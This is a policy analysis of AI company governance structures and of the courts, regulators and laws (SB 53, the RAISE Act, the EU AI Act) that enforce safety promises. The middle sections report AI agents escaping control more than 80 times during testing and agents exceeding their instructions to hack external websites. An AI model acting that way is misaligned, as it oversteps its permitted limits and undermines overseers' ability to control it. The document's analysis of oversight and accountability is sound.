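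When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Seven US states sold pension holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, though the dispute is unlikely to explain all of that fall. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

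Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to be more restrained because investors can remove them. "They can't go too far," he told Gioino. This is an advantage for investors, but it also means that the trustees can insist on something very costly only if the stockholders tolerate it, and safety would depend most on the trust when the cost was very high.

Fried was speaking in June 2026, before Anthropic published its plans for going public. Those plans changed who can overrule the trust. The seven founders now jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Without it they would have had far fewer votes, because they each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and have pledged to give most of their equity away. If most of the founders cannot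 agree, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. The share lapses once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share does not lapse in this way, so the trust should become more powerful as founders leave.

Employees will hold Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, so they presumably cannot remove the trust alone. Going public therefore seems to have protected the trust from public stockholders while leaving it exposed to the people it would most need to restrain.

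The employees' consent is a real condition, and many of them joined Anthropic because they cared about safety. But they also own stock and work for the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive within days.

### What Anthropic tells investors

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document US companies must file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that its governance is "novel". As a public benefit corporation (PBC), it must balance stockholders' returns against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, and the cover does not rank these three.

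OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter on paper than Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors may not count lost sales as a reason to release a dangerous model, while Anthropic's directors may do so as long as they also weigh the danger.

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own staff share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he read the filing, Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to automate AI research.

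Yet five weeks later, Amodei delayed Anthropic's next training run without waiting for anyone else. A duty to balance allows either course, so it hardly limits what he can do.

### Do they all choose money?

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote her November 2026 comparison of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI in the public interest. She compares each company's legal structure with its conduct and does not include xAI. She writes that all three claim AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but they need enormous sums to train and run their models and end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

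In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), her announcement of the report, she makes the more modest claim that corporate structure "alone" does not force companies to live up to their missions. This claim is well supported. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have very different owners, yet all four have weakened their promises to pause even if others don't. A natural explanation is a pressure they share, such as the need for capital.

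The claim about "any tensions" is too strong, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks like a clear exception. After Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ended.

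The refusal may have partly served Anthropic's long-term financial interest by attracting customers and staff who admired it. But if any costly decision can count as a long-term investment, no conduct could contradict the claim that the company acts in its financial interest. The dispute is better evidence about Anthropic's leaders than about its structure, since there is no sign that the trust had to push Amodei to refuse.

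Three companies are also too few to show that structure makes no difference. Suppose a good structure makes leaders put the mission before money in one conflict out of five. If the conflicts are independent, there is still a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that leaders put money first in all of the first five, and an 11% chance that they do so in all of the first ten. Anthropic's trust has chosen a majority of the board only since 2026, so most of the company's history is evidence about a weaker version of the trust.

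It would be just as risky to conclude from the Future of Life Institute's grades that special ownership structures make companies safer. The grades put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI far behind, but Google DeepMind came close to OpenAI without any special structure. Founders who worry about safety are also more likely both to set up a trust and to test their models carefully, so Anthropic's trust may not be the cause of its better grade.

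### Effects that have not shown up yet

A structure can also work by selecting cautious leaders, who would act carefully without any recorded dispute. Anthropic's trust could have this effect, since directors choose the chief executive. This has not been possible so far, because the Amodeis were running the company before the trust existed. The trust may matter more when they leave.

The PBC form may also protect directors from stockholders' lawsuits. Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend a safety delay by arguing that an accident would hurt the business, and American courts seldom second-guess them, so the PBC form helps more when a safe decision plainly costs stockholders money. For example, if a careless competitor made the highest bid for Anthropic, Anthropic's directors would probably have more freedom to refuse it than an ordinary board would. This protection helps leaders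 who already want to be careful but doesn't pressure other leaders to be.

Anthropic defends the trust by saying that it exists for extreme events. The company never expected the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, so their lack of intervention there does not count against them. A fair test would be a decision such as whether to release a model that Amodei considers safe but the trust's directors do not.

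In the two earlier cases on Fried's list, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the guardians used their power in a crisis and lost. Anthropic's trust has some advantages over OpenAI's old board. Its directors sit on the company's own board, and the trustees can replace a director who gives way under pressure. But Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, and if Mowshowitz is right about the voting rules, they might not need to, because they and the founders could outvote the trust.

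## Can courts and regulators enforce voluntary promises?

Courts and regulators can penalize an AI company for misdescribing its safety practices and, under some new laws, for breaking its own published rules. Promises about the future are harder to enforce because leaders can often change them before breaking them. The largest case so far, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, ended in May 2026 without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

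The four main legal routes require different proof.

| Route | What someone must prove | Who usually brings the case |
|---|---|---|
| Charity law | The people in charge departed from the charity's legal purpose or misused its assets | State attorneys general |
| Consumer protection | The company made statements that were likely to mislead people | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
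| Safety framework laws | The company broke its own published rules or omitted something the law requires | The attorneys general of California and New York, and the European Commission |
| Investor disclosure | The company misled investors about something that mattered to the value of its shares | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

### Musk v. Altman

Musk argued that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, which would have obliged OpenAI to use the money for a particular purpose. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaking that trust by building a commercial business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

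OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk therefore had to prove that a binding promise existed before he could prove that anyone had broken it. The existence of such a promise depended on whether the founders' communications with him had established a formal trust (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

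Musk began with 26 claims. In an April brief, OpenAI (2026) listed four claims against it that were ready for trial, including two kinds of fraud. The verdict covered only breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

Musk changed what he was asking the court for three weeks before the trial. According to OpenAI's brief, he had originally asked that the nonprofit, the charity he said he was defending, pay him more than $100 billion. His expert calculated the amount by multiplying the company's value by the nonprofit's share, then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that the expert attributed to Musk.

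On 7 April he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. Press reports put the total at $134 billion or $150 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the October 2025 recapitalization, and order OpenAI to honour its "original charter commitments". The court would have supervised any future product release, fundraising or corporate transaction.

That order would have come closest to enforcing a safety promise. OpenAI objected that a court could not sensibly police its business decisions indefinitely, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware already supervised the nonprofit. The first objection has some merit, because a judge would have had to decide whether releasing a particular model was consistent with benefiting humanity, and the Charter is too vague to settle many such questions.

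The jury did not reach these questions. Musk sued on 5 August 2024 and had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he could not rely on a breach he knew about, or should have known about, before 5 August 2021. American Bazaar gives cut-off dates of 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the other two counts.

OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the profit caps. (The 2023 deal actually kept the caps but allowed them to rise.)

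On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late on every claim. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She had twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts. After hearing the evidence, she said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

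The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Nobody ruled on whether a charitable trust existed or whether Altman breached it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", which is true only of its finding about when Musk should have sued.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court appears not to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. The trial judge suggested that Musk would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings that are well supported by evidence. Even if he won, he would probably only get another trial.

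Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company weakens a promise gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, agreed to rising profit caps in 2023 and removed the caps in 2025. Someone who sued over the 2019 change might have had little harm to show, but by 2025 it could have been too late to challenge that change.

The lawsuit still exposed evidence that no regulator had published, including the terms of Microsoft's cap and sworn testimony about the 2023 dismissal. Executives who expect such exposure may be more careful, but they may also write less down.

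### Why attorneys general usually bring these cases

Musk's case was unusual because donors generally cannot sue a charity for misusing its money. The court had already dismissed three claims in which he tried to recover money on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he had no right to bring them. Musk had left the board in 2018, and OpenAI also argued that California law lets only a director, a minimum number of a charity's members, or the attorney general ask a court to remove a director.

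Such limits exist because a large charity may have thousands of donors and millions of beneficiaries. If any of them could sue over a decision they disliked, the charity might spend much of its money on lawyers. The state therefore acts for all of them. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, far longer than Musk had.

But an attorney general can choose not to act. Musk had named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in his lawsuit, and in February 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). Bonta negotiated with OpenAI instead, and the resulting memorandum of understanding gave the public more than Musk's lawsuit did. But because Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, he would now find it hard to argue that the exchange itself was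 unlawful, though he can still challenge what OpenAI has done since.

### California's lawsuit over safety assurances

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. He can win the unfair competition claim by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, without proving that it meant to deceive anyone. For the nuisance claim, he has to show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares, such as the right to safety.

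California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". OpenAI had repeatedly said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. According to the complaint, these assurances were misleading because OpenAI left protections out of its experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

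The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had not publicly disclosed so many incidents, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, since opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a government database might each count as one incident. Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications.

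OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI may be right to object to being singled out, but that objection doesn't answer the charge that its own assurances were misleading.

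OpenAI has admitted that it missed warnings and did not run its monitoring software on the tests. That helps Bonta, but he still has to connect those failures to particular statements. If OpenAI had said "we monitor every test of a dangerous model", one unmonitored test would prove the statement false, but if it had said only that its monitoring was "robust", its lawyers could argue about what that meant.

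Consumer law is much better suited to claims about what a company does now than to promises about what it will do. A promise is usually deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for thinking it could. To show that OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power was deceptive, for example, Bonta would need evidence of what its leaders intended or could reasonably expect at the time, not just proof that the Superalignment team later received very little. Leaders who sincerely make a promise and later change their minds may therefore escape this kind of liability.

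Bonta could have tried to enforce the MOU instead, but the title of his complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are probably easier to use. To prove that OpenAI's directors had broken the MOU's rule on safety decisions, he would need evidence of what they knew and considered, whereas the public statements and the attack are already on record.

The complaint seeks civil penalties, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and an injunction, which could matter most. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, an assurance that the company can now revise would become a legal duty, and an executive who knowingly ignored it could be held in contempt of court. OpenAI might object, as it did to Musk's proposal, that a judge should not run its business. But a judge could supervise an order about monitoring and isolation far more easily than an order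 to honour the Charter.

### Other state and federal inquiries

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The lawsuit also names Altman personally, whereas California's names only the two organizations. This could give him a stronger reason to check what his company tells the public, but Florida would have to prove he was personally responsible for the alleged deception.

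That same month, 42 state attorneys general opened a joint investigation into OpenAI. New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, user data, the treatment of children and internal policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The investigation mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, so it may have little to do with promises about more advanced AI.

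On 30 September the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) noted that both companies had disclosed incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions and hacked external websites. Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies by mid-October. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC confirmed the inquiry a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The accord is not legally binding, but the FTC can still act against a signatory that deceives consumers about its conduct.

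The FTC has made voluntary promises binding before. It accused Facebook of repeatedly breaking its promise that users could keep their information private, and in 2012 Facebook settled by accepting an order on its privacy practices. The agency later accused Facebook of violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of the previous year's revenue. A similar order could make an AI company's safety assurances enforceable. But the Facebook penalty came seven years after the order, and AI companies now replace their leading models within months.

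### Laws that make companies follow their own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further than consumer law by requiring AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. They must publish these frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize the assessments they made under them. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a developer's framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

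New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act sets more of the rules itself, requiring companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how they can comply, and companies that sign it agree to write and follow a safety framework. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2026.

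These laws cover releases better than they cover testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only in limited circumstances, such as when it injures or kills someone, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents in Bonta's complaint may therefore fall outside the reporting rule. The European law generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so whether it covers an escape during testing is open to dispute. Older laws on deception and nuisance have no such limits, which may be another reason Bonta used them.

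### Did OpenAI skip the assessments it had promised?

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. The newest part of the allegation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law.

OpenAI said in the document that it would assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model to one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards. But *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

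OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work, and that the new document described how this work fitted particular legal requirements. It had published assessments of all these models under the older framework.

This answer is fairly convincing for cyberattacks. OpenAI publicly rated Astra "Critical", so readers learned about the danger even without a tier. The answer is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a public summary of catastrophic risk assessments, so private tiers would probably not be enough. OpenAI could argue that the tests for misbehaviour in its published reports amount to such a summary. The allegation about loss of control looks strong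 unless a court accepts that argument.

The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so any penalty depends on Attorney General Rob Bonta suing. The title of his November complaint does not cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law allows him to sue over breaches of other laws.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." One objection to such laws is therefore that a company's lawyers will recommend modest promises if it can be punished for breaking an ambitious promise but not for making a modest one.

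If SB 53 led companies to weaken their frameworks, we would expect them to have done so mainly after September 2025, when California's governor signed it. But OpenAI added its clause on careless rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard that May, so the enacted law cannot explain either change. The companies might still have been anticipating regulation, since California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

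In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic attributed the change to competition, and it also committed to regular risk reports, which give critics more to check. Google raised one of its security standards in April 2026, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

The separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for legal compliance are better evidence for the objection, since Anthropic's is much weaker than its voluntary policy. A company can therefore make its most impressive promises in a voluntary policy and accept legal duties mainly in a compliance document. SB 53's ban on misleading statements limits this tactic, because it covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in either document. But the ban does not require the company to do everything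 in its voluntary policy.

OpenAI's compliance document is partly a counterexample, since it covers loss of control and manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not. Its four risks are the four that the European code of practice specifies, so European rules seem to have made OpenAI promise more, at least on paper. Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to promise less by specifying the minimum a framework must contain.

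A weaker promise may also be worth having if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a company promises eight weeks of outside testing before every release, but keeps the promise for only a quarter of its models and does no outside testing on the rest, so its models get two weeks on average. If a law led it to promise only three weeks, and it kept that promise for nine in ten models, the average would be 2.7 weeks. But the change would reduce average testing if the company had been keeping its original promise for more than about a third of its models.

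SB 53 does little to stop a company from weakening its framework later. The company must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. Leaders who expect to break a rule in the framework can therefore often change the rule first.

### What companies owe their investors

Companies also have a legal duty not to mislead the people who buy their shares. In a typical fraud suit, investors must show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they lost money because they relied on what it said. They generally don't have to prove intent if the misleading statement was in the registration document for a public share sale. Anthropic's shares already trade publicly, and OpenAI has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

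The SEC can also pursue a chief executive personally, as it did at Boeing. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. If an AI company told investors that it tested every model for loss of control, and its chief executive knew this was false, the SEC could bring a similar case.

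This route enforces honesty towards investors rather than safety. A company can protect itself by warning investors of a danger without reducing it. Anthropic already warns of catastrophic risks and unusual governance in its filing, so a shareholder would struggle to claim that either came as a surprise. Investors can also recover only their own losses. If a company breaks a safety promise and its shares rise, they have nothing to recover, however much danger the company has created for everyone else.

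### Are the penalties large enough?

OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is about $50 billion, or $137 million a day. The table compares this revenue with the largest fines under the three safety framework laws.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time in which OpenAI takes in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 11 minutes, or 32 minutes |
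| EU AI Act | The higher of 3% of worldwide annual revenue and €15 million | About 11 days |

If a court treated each of the 12 missing risk tiers (four for each of the three releases) as a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum fine would be $12 million, or about two hours of OpenAI's revenue. A delay that costs OpenAI 1% of its revenue for a single day is more expensive than the maximum fine for one violation. New York's legislature originally passed fines ten times as high as those in the final RAISE Act, but even the original fines would have been small compared with the cost of a long delay. The maximum European fine, about $1.5 billion, is large enough to affect a decision about a release.

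The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 communications. OpenAI's potential penalty therefore depends largely on how a court would count violations. One for each of the 80 losses of control would come to at most $200,000, while one for each of a million misled users could come to $2.5 billion.

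Orders that restrict what a company does can constrain it more than fines. OpenAI's leaders could treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense, but they could not pay to get out of an injunction. A California judge could stop OpenAI from running certain tests until it has better safeguards, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale.
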